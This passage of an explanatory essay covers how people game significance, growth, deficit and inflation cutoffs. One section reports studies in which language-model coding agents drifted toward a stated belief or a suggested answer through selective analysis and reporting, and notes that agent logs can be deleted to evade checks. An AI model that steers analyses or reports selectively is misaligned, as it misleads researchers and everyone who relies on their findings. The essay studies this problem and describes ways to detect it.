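| Method | Where the comparison comes from | Just passed, compared with just failed |
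|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | The researcher assigns people by lot | Fewer |
| Regression discontinuity | People just above and just below some official cutoff | 3 per cent more |
| Instrumental variables | An outside nudge, such as living near a college | 18 per cent more |
| Difference-in-differences | Changes in a group that a policy affected and one that it did not | 25 per cent more |

All four groups of researchers face the same 0.05 cutoff and publish in the same journals, so the shape of the target cannot explain the differences. A likely explanation is that some methods leave researchers more discretion. An economist who uses an outside nudge has to choose the nudge, the sample and the other factors to adjust for, while a trial settles many of these questions in advance. Results also piled up at a second cutoff that applies only to the nudge method. By convention, a statistic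 that measures the strength of the nudge should exceed 10, and far too many studies reported values just over 10.

Brodeur and colleagues checked some rival explanations. If researchers planned their samples to be just large enough for a significant result, this should show up most in randomised trials, where they choose the sample size, but it does not. Pressure from referees does not seem to explain the pattern either, since earlier drafts had much the same distribution as the published articles. The drafts cannot show how many papers the journals rejected or the authors never wrote.

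Rounding matters here too. A result passes when the estimate is at least 1.96 times its standard error, which measures its uncertainty. If an article prints an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, the ratio appears to be 2, which passes, but before rounding it could have been anything from 1 to 5. Kranz and Pütz (2022), in a comment on *Methods Matter*, adjusted for rounding. The evidence at the 5 per cent cutoff disappeared for difference-in-differences but remained for instrumental variables. In their reply, *Methods matter* (2022), Brodeur and colleagues accept that the difference-in-differences result was their "shakiest finding".

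No method showed a pile-up at the stricter cutoff of 0.01, even though many articles give an extra star to results that reach it. If reaching 0.05 already earns most of the reward, this fits the view that people stop gaming a measure once they pass the cutoff.

### A stricter cutoff, none, or a plan filed in advance

Some scientists want to lower the cutoff to 0.005. With 20 independent tries and no real effect, the chance of at least one false pass would fall from 64 per cent to about 10 per cent. But honest researchers would need about 70 per cent more participants per study to keep a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect.

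Geneticists who scan the whole genome for links to a disease already use a much stricter cutoff of 0.00000005. They know a scan involves about a million tests, so they can correct for them by dividing 0.05 by that number. Nobody can make the same correction for the vitamin researcher without knowing how many analyses she tried. The lack of a pile-up at 0.01 in economics is only weak evidence that none would appear at 0.005, because researchers had no need to reach 0.01. If journals required 0.005 for publication, some researchers would start aiming for it.

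Others would abandon the cutoff. An early version of the *Star Wars* paper, which Blattman quotes on his blog, reports less inflation of results in articles that did not mark significance with stars. Authors who leave out the stars may be more careful, so this is weak evidence that removing them changes behaviour. The journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned p-values in 2015. Ronald Fricker and colleagues read the articles it published in 2016 and found several whose authors claimed more than their data could support. Without a cutoff, a researcher can still choose the analysis with the largest effect, and readers lose a rough check on whether chance could explain it.

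Outside control takes two main forms. In a *pre-analysis plan*, the researcher records which outcome and which test she will use before she sees the data. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. A plan makes hidden attempts easier to spot. A registered report also removes the reward for a low p-value and allows the 19 unsuccessful laboratories to publish their results.

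The evidence for preregistration and registered reports is stronger than the evidence for changing the cutoff. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Ordinary care had also improved by then, which would have left new treatments less room to help. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 96 per cent of ordinary articles reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

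A plan has to be specific to have an effect. In a later study of nearly 16,000 tests from randomised trials in economics, Brodeur and colleagues found that registering a trial did not by itself reduce p-hacking, but trials with a detailed pre-analysis plan showed less of it. Registering only a study's title leaves all the choices open. Researchers using historical data have a different problem, because they may have looked at it before writing the plan.

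### When a language model runs the analyses

Until recently, the time needed to write and check an analysis limited how often anyone could try to reach the significance cutoff. *Coding agents*, language models that can write and run programs, have removed much of this limit. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 20 per cent of quantitative social scientists, and 39 per cent of economists, regularly used them.

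In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski gave the agent Claude Code a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent tested every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that better-educated people had fewer monthly leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. If the dataset had ten variables, there would be 45 pairs, and even with no real patterns, at least one of 45 independent tests would give a p-value that low more than half the time. The agent disclosed that it had tested every pair, which many published articles do not do, and Kucharski had asked for a search.

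The more serious worry is that an agent will search for a particular answer without being openly asked to. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which agents inflated their estimates when researchers explicitly pushed them to p-hack, but changed them only modestly when a prompt merely suggested a direction.

Miao and colleagues tested a subtler influence. They gave agents a short statement of belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. They did not tell any agent to find a significant result. The study had four research questions, with two opposing beliefs for each question and 20 agents for each belief. Every agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its final answer.

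Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between them grew with each round and widened again when they chose which analysis to report. Agents who started with a favourable view of immigration preferred to measure it by the number of new arrivals, which tended to give positive effects, rather than by the number of immigrants already living in a country, which tended to give negative ones. The final gap was 72 per cent as large as the one between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare.

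An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. An editor who reads only the final report is therefore unlikely to notice the search behind it. The experiment had no cutoff and no reward for passing one, so this kind of selection doesn't require a 0.05 threshold, only a preferred answer and many defensible ways of reaching it.

*SocSci-Repro-Bench*, by Alizadeh and colleagues, used the same survey and found a different weakness. According to Vaughan's *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), two agents each carried out an open-ended analysis 20 times, and the share of verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 10 to 90 per cent when the prompt suggested it was true. The statistical analysis stayed the same, but the agents left out a rule for judging the results. Miao's agents had ten rounds to steer towards an answer,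 which may be why their estimates moved as well.

The case for a stricter cutoff is also weaker when attempts are cheap. Miao and colleagues put the cost of one analysis at about 1.6 cents. If there is no effect and the tries are independent, an agent needs an average of 20 tries to get a p-value below 0.05 and 200 to get one below 0.005. The stricter cutoff therefore raises the average cost of a false finding from about 32 cents to $3.20.

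But agents can also keep a complete record of what they tried, which human researchers rarely do. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 agent analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, at a cost of about 100 dollars, and compared them with the human teams' published results. If a team's analysis was a typical choice, its result should fall among the most extreme 5 per cent of the agents' results about one time in 20. Of the human teams' statistically significant results, 40 per cent fell in that range, compared with 16.7 per cent of the agents' own significant results. This suggests a good deal of selective reporting by people, provided that the agents' analyses are a fair sample of the reasonable ones.

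*Inference after coding agents* describes a way to correct the p-value by resetting the agent and rerunning it on altered versions of the data. Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03. In a simplified version of the method, a checker gives the agent 1,000 datasets in which the effect does not exist, and it finds a p-value of 0.03 or lower in 200 of them. The chance of getting such a result by luck is then about 20 per cent rather than 3 per cent. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) combines a log of the agent's search with a simpler check, a final test on data the agent did not see during the search.

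Pre-analysis plans need more care when a language model also produces the data, for example by labeling thousands of comments as friendly or hostile. A researcher can change the prompt, get a new dataset within minutes and then register a plan that she already knows will work. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that she commit to running her plan on a model that does not yet exist. The checks on agents are easier to evade, because a researcher who runs an agent on her own computer can delete the logs of failed searches. A journal would have to run the agent itself to know how many searches it had tried.

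## Growth and deficit figures: when a government reports on its own target

Governments often set a target for their own economy and also employ the statisticians who report whether they met it. The pattern of false figures should depend on what the government gains from them. Suppose a region's target is 8 per cent growth. If officials care only about reaching it, a region that really grew by 7.8 per cent will report 8, and one that grew by 9 will report 9. The false figures will cluster at the target and leave a gap just below it. If officials want the highest figure they can report without being caught, both regions will add, say, half a point, and the figures won't cluster at the target.

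### Growth and promotion in China

China's economic reforms, which began in 1978, gave provincial and city leaders control over local resources and made them answerable for the results. Economic performance largely replaced political conformity as the test of a good official. Provincial leaders whose economies did well were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Each December the central leadership sets a national growth target. Provinces and the prefectures below them announce their own targets at congresses early in the new year. Local governments also collect the data used to judge whether they met those targets.

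Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets*, subtracted the target from reported growth for each province and prefecture between 2002 and 2015. Among prefectures, 171 reports just met or beat the target and 36 just missed it. Among provinces, the numbers were 39 and 11.

Rounding could explain some of this, as it did with Pakistani taxpayers, because targets are often whole numbers. In a draft of the study, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2014) found too many reports exactly one point above target. But the two bins just above target were the fullest in the distribution, so rounding is unlikely to be the main cause.

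Harder work throughout the year is not a good explanation either, because it would raise all the figures without creating a gap just below the target. Late spending could create one, since an official who sees in November that growth is heading for 7.8 per cent can bring forward a road project.

Lyu and colleagues tried to separate such spending from false entries. They predicted each region's growth from its electricity use, freight and bank loans, and treated the remainder as growth that existed only in the figures. The jump at the target was clear in the remainder and weaker in the predicted part. But in the draft, the three indicators explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in provincial growth. The remainder therefore includes real growth in restaurants, software firms and other businesses that need little freight, which makes it weak evidence of falsification. The characteristics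 of governors who just met their targets are a better clue to motive. These governors more often had long tenures and no connections to higher officials, and they probably needed good figures most.

Some of the response was certainly real. Chang et al. (2025) found that regions falling short of their targets increased infrastructure investment, land sales and borrowing. Between 2011 and 2019, overly optimistic targets added the equivalent of 14 per cent of GDP to local government debt. The cost of building a bridge counts towards GDP even if nobody uses it, so much of this was probably effort diversion. According to SCCEI's *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, the once-strong link between local growth and firms' revenue, retail sales and productivity fell to almost nothing over the same years.

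### More than the pile-up can explain

If the bins on either side of the target would otherwise have held about the same number of prefecture reports, roughly 70 reports were moved from just below the target to just above it. The draft had 2,442 reports up to 2012 alone, so this is less than 3 per cent of the total. Some reports may have started further below the target or ended further above it, which would raise the number. Even so, such small increases could not add much to national growth.

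The national figures seem to be wrong by much more than that. The National Bureau of Statistics, which compiles them, knows that local figures are too high and has adjusted them down by an average of about 5 per cent of GDP since the mid-2000s. Part of the excess is innocent, because two provinces can count the same output. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) re-estimated growth from value-added tax data and other indicators that are harder for local officials to alter. They concluded that the bureau's corrections had been too small after 2008, and that growth from 2008 to 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year lower than the official figures. That would make the economy about 12 per cent smaller in 2016 than reported.

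An error of that size looks more like the result of raising figures across the board, as Chinese cities seem to have done with their air-quality reports. Officials had a reason to do this because they also competed with each other, and every extra tenth of a point helps in a ranking. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *GDP growth incentives and earnings management*, found that companies were more likely to manage their reported earnings in provinces growing more slowly than the country or neighbouring provinces.

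Tax data can show that a growth figure is too high, but not who raised it or why. They also contain errors, because receipts change when the level of evasion does. The bureau has had firms send their data straight to its headquarters instead of through local officials, but those officials still have influence over the firms.

### A range for 2026

China's growth target for 2026 is a range of 4.5 to 5 per cent, and the government "will strive for better in practice", according to ECNS's *Numbers of Two Sessions* (2026). Zhou and Ouyang, in *China sets 2026 economic growth target at 4.5-5 per cent* (2026), report that the premier said the year's targets leave some room for structural adjustment, risk prevention and reform. China also used ranges in 2016 and 2019, according to Pan-African News Wire's *China Sets 4.5-5% GDP Growth Target for 2026* (2026). A consultant quoted in the same article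 says the new target lets the government deal with real problems without pursuing growth above all else.

This range works more like a cutoff at 4.5 per cent with encouragement to go further, or a cutoff at 5 if officials believe the upper figure is what matters. It differs from the range for the café's fridge because nobody will count growth of 5.5 per cent as a miss. In their draft, Lyu and colleagues treated the few prefectures that announced "7%-8%" as aiming for 8. Growth in the first half of 2026 was 4.7 per cent, according to People's Daily's *China striving to ensure good start to 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026), which is comfortable if the real target is 4.5 but too low if it is 5. The range will reduce the temptation to falsify only if superiors treat growth of 4.6 per cent as no worse than 5.

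### Greece and the 3 per cent limit

Euro-area countries are supposed to keep their budget deficit, the amount by which government spending exceeds revenue, to 3 per cent of GDP or less. A country had to meet this limit to adopt the euro, which Greece adopted in 2001, and a country that exceeds it comes under EU supervision. Governments report their own deficits to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, twice a year.

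The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) includes a table of revisions to Greece's figures. For 2000 to 2003, the table compares the figures Greece reported in March 2004 with those it reported that September. For 2006 to 2008, it compares the first spring figure with the one from October 2009.

| Year | Earlier figure (% of GDP) | Later figure (% of GDP) |
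|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 2006 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 2007 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 2008 | 5.0 | 7.7 |

The 2007 figure looks like threshold gaming. Greece first reported a deficit of 2.8 per cent, just inside the limit, which was revised to 3.5 after Eurostat's visits in 2008. The figures for other years fit less well. Greece could have met the rule in 2000 to 2003 by reporting 2.9 per cent, but it reported 2.0 or less. A government that expects corrections may want a safety margin, and lenders and voters prefer a smaller deficit whatever the limit is. In 2008 the misreporting continued even though the reported deficit was already far over the limit, where a person in the model would have given up.

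In the earlier years, Greece mostly misreported military spending. The authorities told Eurostat that they had full information on deliveries of military equipment, but deliveries were confidential and only a small part of the cost reached the accounts. This accounted for 1.9 of the 2.1 percentage points later added to the reported deficit for 2000.

### Which errors were deliberate?

Documents gave the Commission better evidence of intent than a distribution of reported figures could. In April 2009 the General Accounting Office, part of the finance ministry, reported an interest adjustment of 45 million euros, although its own debt division had calculated the correct figure of 495 million in March. The Commission classed this as deliberate misreporting, along with the office's treatment of some cancelled swaps and closed accounts. Together, the three entries lowered the reported 2008 deficit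 by 960 million euros, or 0.4 per cent of GDP. The Commission also found that the statistics office had deliberately misreported by leaving out about 1 billion euros of unpaid hospital bills that its own survey had found. It attributed other errors, such as an optimistic estimate of taxes for January and February, to method.

The correction was also partly wrong. Greece sent Eurostat one set of figures on 2 October 2009, two days before a general election that brought in a new government, and another on 21 October. In the second set, the finance ministry had the statisticians add 2.5 billion euros of hospital debts to 2008 over their objections, although nobody knew the true total or had shown that it all belonged to that year. These debts made up two-fifths of the increase in the 2008 deficit, and the Commission called adding them a wrong decision on method. A new government may want to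 assign old debts to its predecessor's term, but the Commission does not say that this was the reason. Records can prove that an office knew the right figure and sent a different one, but they seldom show who wanted the change or whether they were thinking of the limit, the election or the bond market.

Greece faced mild consequences for misreporting. Eurostat made ten visits to Greece and publicly questioned its figures five times, but had no power to audit the offices that supplied them. In 2004 the Commission began legal proceedings over the earlier misreporting, and it ended them in 2007 after Greece changed some of its procedures. Greece planned a 2009 deficit of 3.7 per cent of GDP, but the deficit eventually came to 15.4 per cent, according to investingLive. Much of that difference reflects the recession and overspending rather than false reporting.

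### Borrowing that stays out of the deficit

A government can also keep its deficit down by choosing how to classify a payment. Each year,

increase in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment

The *stock-flow adjustment* covers changes in debt that do not come from the deficit, such as borrowing to buy shares. Suppose a country with a GDP of 100 billion euros borrows 3.5 billion and gives 0.7 billion of it to a state tram company. If the payment counts as spending, the deficit is 3.5 per cent. If it counts as a purchase of shares, the deficit is 2.8 per cent, but the debt still rises by 3.5 billion. If the company will never earn a return, counting the payment as a share purchase is manipulation, because only the classification has changed. Greece recorded payments to two unprofitable public companies as share purchases, although the Commission thought the likely cause was poor information.

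In a 2006 study, the economists Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff concluded that EU budget rules had led governments to hide deficits in this adjustment, especially in recessions, when cutting the deficit is most painful. Researchers can see from data on many countries that the adjustment tends to grow when the rules become harder to meet, but they can't tell from these data whether a particular share purchase was meant to hide a deficit, because governments also buy shares as genuine investments.

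### Growth seen from space

Governments also have reason to exaggerate growth when nobody has set a target. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official GDP with the light that satellites record at night, which governments can hardly falsify. The basic equation is

ln(GDP) = β × ln(lights) + γ × autocracy + δ × ln(lights) × autocracy + country and year effects

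β is the percentage by which reported GDP rises when a fully democratic country becomes 1 per cent brighter, and δ is how much larger that rise is in an autocracy. The country and year effects remove lasting differences between countries and changes that affect all of them at once, such as a new satellite.

Martinez's study of 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 found that, for the same growth in night-time light, autocracies reported more economic growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study gives the example of a true rate of 2 per cent reported as 2.7. An earlier draft, Martinez (2018), put the exaggeration at 15 to 30 per cent in the most autocratic countries, so the exact size is uncertain.

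The method assumes that, without manipulation, the form of government would not affect how light relates to GDP. This assumption could fail if, for example, autocracies grow in ways that produce little light. Martinez checked differences in industry, urbanisation, access to electricity and the quality of statistical offices, and none explained the gap. In the draft, the gap was larger in years of low growth and before elections, when good news helps a ruler most. It appeared in investment and government spending, which depend on the government's own information, but not in private consumption or trade, which surveys and trading partners can help check. This supports the view that control of the record matters most.

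One cutoff affected the figures by giving governments a reason to look poor. The poorest countries can get grants and cheap loans from an arm of the World Bank until their income passes a set level. Among countries that began below that level, the gap appeared only after they had passed it and no longer had that reason.

These results describe autocracies on average. They don't show that any one government falsified its figures, because its economy may be unusual for honest reasons. The method also can't detect whether reports cluster at a particular growth rate, because it estimates only how steeply GDP rises with light. The larger gap in bad years could mean that rulers aim for an unwritten minimum rate of growth that they consider respectable. Democracies are not a perfect standard of honesty either. Chan and co-authors, also using night lights, found that overstating growth by 1 per cent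 in democracies came before a rise of about 0.5 per cent in support for the government. If democracies exaggerate too, autocracies exaggerate by more than the comparison suggests.

### Argentina's prices

Argentina understated its inflation from 2007 to 2015. For *Online and official price indexes*, Cavallo checked official figures against prices collected from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, inflation in the online prices roughly matched the official rate. In Argentina, the official rate averaged 8.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2011 and the online rate 20.1 per cent, according to Cavallo's *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (2021). Over four years, prices would rise by 39 per cent at the first rate and more than double at the second.

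A gap of nearly 12 points a year is hard to explain by the use of a single supermarket, since the match elsewhere was close. The prices alone don't show whether the index was manipulated or badly compiled. The evidence of intent is the government's conduct. According to Cavallo's slides, it tried to find out which shops the statisticians were sampling, and the statistics office was then subject to "intervention".

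No cutoff explains how far Argentina understated inflation. Payments on part of its debt rose with the official price index, so every point taken off inflation saved the government money. On a bond of 100 pesos, four years at the official rate would raise the debt to about 139 pesos, compared with 208 at the rate estimated from online prices. Shoppers could see prices for themselves, and a later study that Martinez cites found that Argentine households interpreted the suspect figures in a sophisticated way. Bondholders could distrust the index too, but their payments still depended on it.

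## Inflation targets: do points, tolerance bands and ranges work differently?

Most central banks with an inflation target play no part in measuring inflation, unlike Argentina's government, which interfered with its own price index. False figures therefore seldom distort comparisons of point targets, tolerance bands and ranges.

Under *inflation targeting*, a government or central bank announces the inflation rate it wants, usually 2 or 3 per cent a year, and the central bank adjusts interest rates to reach it. New Zealand began in 1989 and most rich countries followed. When inflation is too high, the bank raises interest rates, so borrowing costs more, people spend less, and firms find it harder to raise prices. The announcement also helps, because a union and an employer who both expect prices to rise by 2 per cent next year will probably agree a pay rise that makes 2 per cent easier to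 reach. Economists call expectations *anchored* when they stay near the target whatever the current inflation rate.

A central bank cannot hit its target exactly, because interest rate changes typically take one to two years to affect prices. If a drought doubles the price of vegetables in June, the bank can do nothing about July's inflation figure. Ehrmann (2021), in *Point Targets, Tolerance Bands, or Target Ranges?*, studied 20 economies. In 48 per cent of his observations, inflation had spent at least six of the previous 12 months outside the band or range, or more than one percentage point from a point target.

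### What a miss costs

Economists usually assume that a central bank's dislike of a miss grows with the square of its size. For a target of 2 per cent and inflation of π per cent,

loss = (π − 2)²

Orphanides and Wieland (2000), in *Inflation zone targeting*, considered a bank that sees no loss at all inside a zone. If the zone runs from 1 to 3 per cent, then

loss = 0 inside the zone, and (distance to the nearest edge)² outside it

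| Inflation | Loss around a point of 2 | Loss around a zone of 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3.5% | 2.25 | 0.25 |

When inflation is 2.5 per cent, a central bank with a point target wants it lower, while one with a target zone is satisfied. At 3.5 per cent both want it lower, but the bank with the zone is only as concerned as the first bank was at 2.5 per cent. Orphanides and Wieland show that a bank with a zone has strong reasons to abandon the conventional rule of adjusting policy in proportion to inflation's distance from the target.

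Uncertainty makes the two banks more alike. Suppose inflation is equally likely to turn out one point above or one point below the forecast. A bank with a zone of 1 to 3 that forecasts 2.9 ends up at 1.9 or 3.9, for an average loss of about 0.4. If it aims for 2, it ends up at 1 or 3 and loses nothing. Like a teacher who does not know the pass mark, it has a reason to care about differences well inside the cutoff. This may explain the economist Lars Svensson's observation, quoted in *Point versus Band Targets for Inflation* (Beechey and Österholm, 2018), that a central bank with a range "seems to aim for the middle". If forecasts were never wrong by more than a quarter of a point, the same bank would have no reason to prefer 2 to 2.7.

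### When vagueness is more believable

The economist Jeremy Stein argued in 1989 that a central bank may have to be vague to be believed. Suppose a bank privately plans an inflation rate between 0 and 4 per cent, and the public thinks every rate in that range is equally likely. The bank always wants people to expect half a point less than it plans, because low expectations hold down wages. If it plans 3.5, it is tempted to announce 3. People who understand this add half a point to whatever it announces, so it is tempted to announce 2.5, and soon people can learn nothing from its announcements.

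Now suppose the bank can only say "below 3" or "above 3". People who hear "above 3" expect 3.5 on average, and people who hear "below 3" expect 1.5. A bank that plans 3.5 would like them to expect 3. If it tells the truth, their expectation is half a point too high, but if it lies, their expectation is a point and a half too low. It therefore tells the truth, as does a bank with any other plan. With a pass mark, a small lie can bring a large gain, but here the only possible lie changes expectations by two points, which is too much to help the bank.

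The argument applies to a central bank that wants to mislead people and cannot commit itself in advance, so it may describe countries with weak institutions better than those whose central banks have met their targets for decades. Ehrmann cites a study by Carare and Stone which found that countries with weaker institutions tend to adopt less clear targets.

### Missing less often

A simpler argument for an interval is that the central bank will miss it less often than a point. If inflation is normally distributed around 2 per cent with a standard deviation of one percentage point, it will be exactly 2.0 per cent, to one decimal place, only 4 per cent of the time. It will be between 1 and 3 per cent about 68 per cent of the time, and between 0 and 4 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. But a target of 0 to 4 per cent gives wage negotiators much less guidance about future inflation than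 a target of 2 per cent.

Sweden's inflation target had a tolerance band from 1993 until 2010, then became a point target without one. Andersson and Jonung (2017), in *Inflation targets and the benefits of an explicit tolerance band*, compare the two periods and support a band, concluding that it would help the public understand that the central bank does not fully control inflation. They suggest setting its width from past results. Sweden brought back an interval in 2017, calling it a "variation band".

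This kind of slack protected the doctor with 20 patients from bad luck, but it helps only if the interval is wide enough. If people treat missing a narrow band as a serious failure, the bank may lose more trust than it would by missing a point that nobody expected it to hit.

### Room for other goals

Critics of inflation targeting say that it makes central banks neglect employment and financial stability, much as paying teachers by test scores can make them neglect whatever the test leaves out. An interval target might reduce this neglect. If inflation is 2.9 per cent and the range is 1 to 3, the bank can leave it at 2.9 to protect jobs or bring it down to 1.5, and still meet the target. With a point target of 2, it has to plan a return to 2.

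Beechey and Österholm simulated an economy in which people forecast inflation from past inflation. They compared a bank that always aims for 2 per cent with one whose aim wanders between 1 and 3 and tends to rise when prices jump. In their first simulation, the wandering aim increased the variance of inflation from 1.09 to 1.31 but reduced the variance of the *output gap*, the difference between what the economy produces and what it can sustain, from 0.39 to 0.33. This was better overall only for a bank that cared much more about output than inflation. With preferences closer to those that central banks are thought to have, the point target almost always did better. These results come from the wandering aim, so a bank that had a range but always aimed for the middle would behave just like the bank with the point target.

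Apel and Claussen (2017), in *Inflation targets and intervals*, add that if people trust the target, the central bank can take account of jobs and output without an interval, because people will expect inflation to return to 2 per cent even if it does so slowly. A tolerance band could increase this freedom by increasing trust. It could also reduce the bank's freedom if inflation outside the band has very serious consequences, according to a summary of the article by Sweden's central bank (Sveriges Riksbank, 2017).

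The American economist Frederic Mishkin warned that an interval can "take on a life of its own". Newspapers and politicians then ask whether inflation is inside the interval instead of how far it is from the middle. If the upper limit is 3 per cent, a rise from 2.9 to 3.1 per cent attracts more attention than one from 2.1 to 2.9. A bank that responds to this pressure will do little inside the interval and a lot outside it. The Banque de France describes a model by Le Bihan and colleagues in which even a slightly weaker reaction inside the band requires a very strong one outside to keep inflation equally stable.

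### Forecasts for the next year or two

Ehrmann tested these arguments on professional economists' forecasts for 10 advanced and 10 emerging economies, from three years before each country adopted its target until early 2020. The three kinds of target were about equally successful at keeping inflation within a percentage point of the centre, so he asked whether they affected expectations differently. His main test was how much forecasts for the next calendar year moved when the latest recorded inflation was one percentage point higher. Smaller movements mean better-anchored expectations.

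| Type of target | Before the target | Under the target |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Point with a tolerance band | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Range | 0.43 | 0.22 |

Forecasts were steadiest under ranges, but those countries also had the steadiest forecasts before any target existed, and all three groups improved by about the same amount, between 0.21 and 0.25. In advanced economies, the countries that chose ranges started worst and improved most, from 0.77 to 0.22, while those with points went from 0.55 to 0.32. In emerging economies, the countries with points improved most, from 0.83 to 0.29, compared with 0.40 to 0.20 for those with ranges. These results are evidence against the idea that a range loosens expectations over the next year or two, but weaker evidence that it tightens them.

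The best evidence for bands and ranges comes from advanced economies where inflation had been off target for months. Under point targets, forecasts then became about 65 per cent more responsive to the latest inflation figure, which suggests that forecasters were losing confidence in the target. Under bands and ranges, responsiveness barely changed or fell.

In emerging economies, leaving a range seems to have done more harm. Ehrmann measured disagreement by the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of next-year inflation forecasts. When inflation spent long periods out of bounds, this gap widened by about 0.15 percentage points under ranges, compared with 0.07 under tolerance bands and 0.04 under point targets. Forecasters disagreed significantly more when inflation was outside a range than when it had missed a point target, although the widening itself was not statistically significant.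 Only 286 of the 2,156 monthly observations of targets in emerging economies come from ranges, so a few countries' troubles could account for much of the result.

### Forecasts for six years ahead

In *Anchoring of Inflation Expectations*, Grosse-Steffen (2021) examined longer-term forecasts, two to six years ahead, in 29 countries between 2005 and 2020. He used the average, spread, and highest and lowest forecasts in each survey to estimate the share of forecasters who expected inflation within a tenth of a percentage point of the target, or of the midpoint if the target was a range. He grouped bands around a point target and ranges with an emphasised midpoint together as "hybrids".

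Forecasts six years ahead were 90 per cent more likely to be close to the target under a point target than to the midpoint under a plain range, and 60 per cent more likely under a hybrid, which is a point target with a tolerance band. If 20 per cent of forecasters were close to the midpoint of a range, for example, 38 per cent would be close under a point target and 32 per cent under a hybrid. The difference between points and hybrids was not statistically significant, so a band seems to do little harm as long as the central bank also sets a point target within it. After inflation had been off target for years, extreme forecasts increased least under point targets.

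Grosse-Steffen also compared point targets with loose definitions of price stability without an exact number. Forecasts were closer to the target when the bank named a point, which counts against Stein's case for vagueness, at least in countries that already publish an aim.

Part of the gap between points and ranges comes from how Grosse-Steffen defined success. He counts a forecast of 2.6 per cent as badly anchored when the range is 1 to 3, but a central bank with a true range would be satisfied with that forecast. His results also control for lasting differences between countries, so they depend heavily on the few countries that changed the form of their target during his sample period, such as New Zealand, which began to stress its midpoint in 2012.

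### How both results can be right

Suppose one country has a range of 1 to 3 per cent, and forecasters there always expect 2.6, whether inflation is 2 or 4. A second country has a point target of 2, and forecasters expect 2.0 when inflation is 2 and 2.3 when it is 4. The range does better on Ehrmann's test, because expectations in the first country do not respond to current inflation. The point does better on Grosse-Steffen's test, because expectations in the second country are nearer to the target.

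The two studies also looked at different forecast horizons. An economist forecasting next year's inflation starts from this year's, and may think that a bank with a range has less need to react suddenly. An economist forecasting six years ahead mostly has to guess where the bank wants inflation to end up, and she can't learn that from a range. The studies classify targets differently too. Ehrmann describes New Zealand as having always had a range, while Grosse-Steffen counts a range with an emphasised midpoint as a hybrid, so the same policy could count in favour of ranges in one study and of hybrids in the other.

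### Recent choices

Central banks have mostly moved towards naming a point. In November 2025, South Africa replaced its range of 3 to 6 per cent, which dated from 2000, with a target of 3 per cent and a tolerance band of one percentage point on either side. Inflation expectations had often been close to the top of the old range, and from 2017 the central bank had stressed the midpoint of 4.5 per cent to bring them down. The new target is lower as well as more precise, so it will be hard to tell which change caused any improvement.

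The European Central Bank aimed for inflation "below, but close to, 2%" until July 2021, when it adopted a target of exactly 2% and said that misses in either direction were equally undesirable. It kept this policy in its 2025 review. But *The Eurozone as an Inflation Target Zone*, a 2022 working paper, models the policy as a zone with upper and lower bounds within which the bank may choose not to act. Whether a target works as a point or a range depends partly on how the central bank responds to small misses.

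The Federal Reserve kept its 2 per cent goal in its August 2025 review but dropped its 2020 promise to make up for periods of low inflation by allowing inflation above 2 per cent. In 2017, Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump chose in January 2026 to lead the Federal Reserve, proposed an objective of around 1 to 2 per cent with a band of acceptable outcomes. The Bank of Canada aims for 2 per cent, the midpoint of a range of 1 to 3. Its agreement with the government runs to the end of 2026, and its governor said in August 2025 that the review before then would not reopen the 2 per cent target.

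### A letter to the Chancellor

The Bank of England has an inflation target of 2 per cent. If inflation goes above 3 per cent or below 1 per cent, the governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, explaining why and what the Bank is doing about it. If inflation is still outside those limits three months later, the governor must write again. The first letter came in April 2007, when inflation had reached 3.1 per cent. In October 2022 inflation was 11.1 per cent, and the governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote the required letters and remained in office.

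A false figure just above the cutoff would therefore gain the governor little, because it would spare him only an embarrassing letter. He would also need the cooperation of the Office for National Statistics, which compiles the index and does not answer to him. Chinese city officials had much more to gain from lying and could do it much more easily, because their promotion depended partly on readings their own staff produced.

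A central bank can do little in the last few weeks to bring inflation down from 3.1% to 3.0%, because interest rates work too slowly. It is like a driving theory candidate with 42 correct answers on a computer-marked paper, who cannot turn a near miss into a pass.

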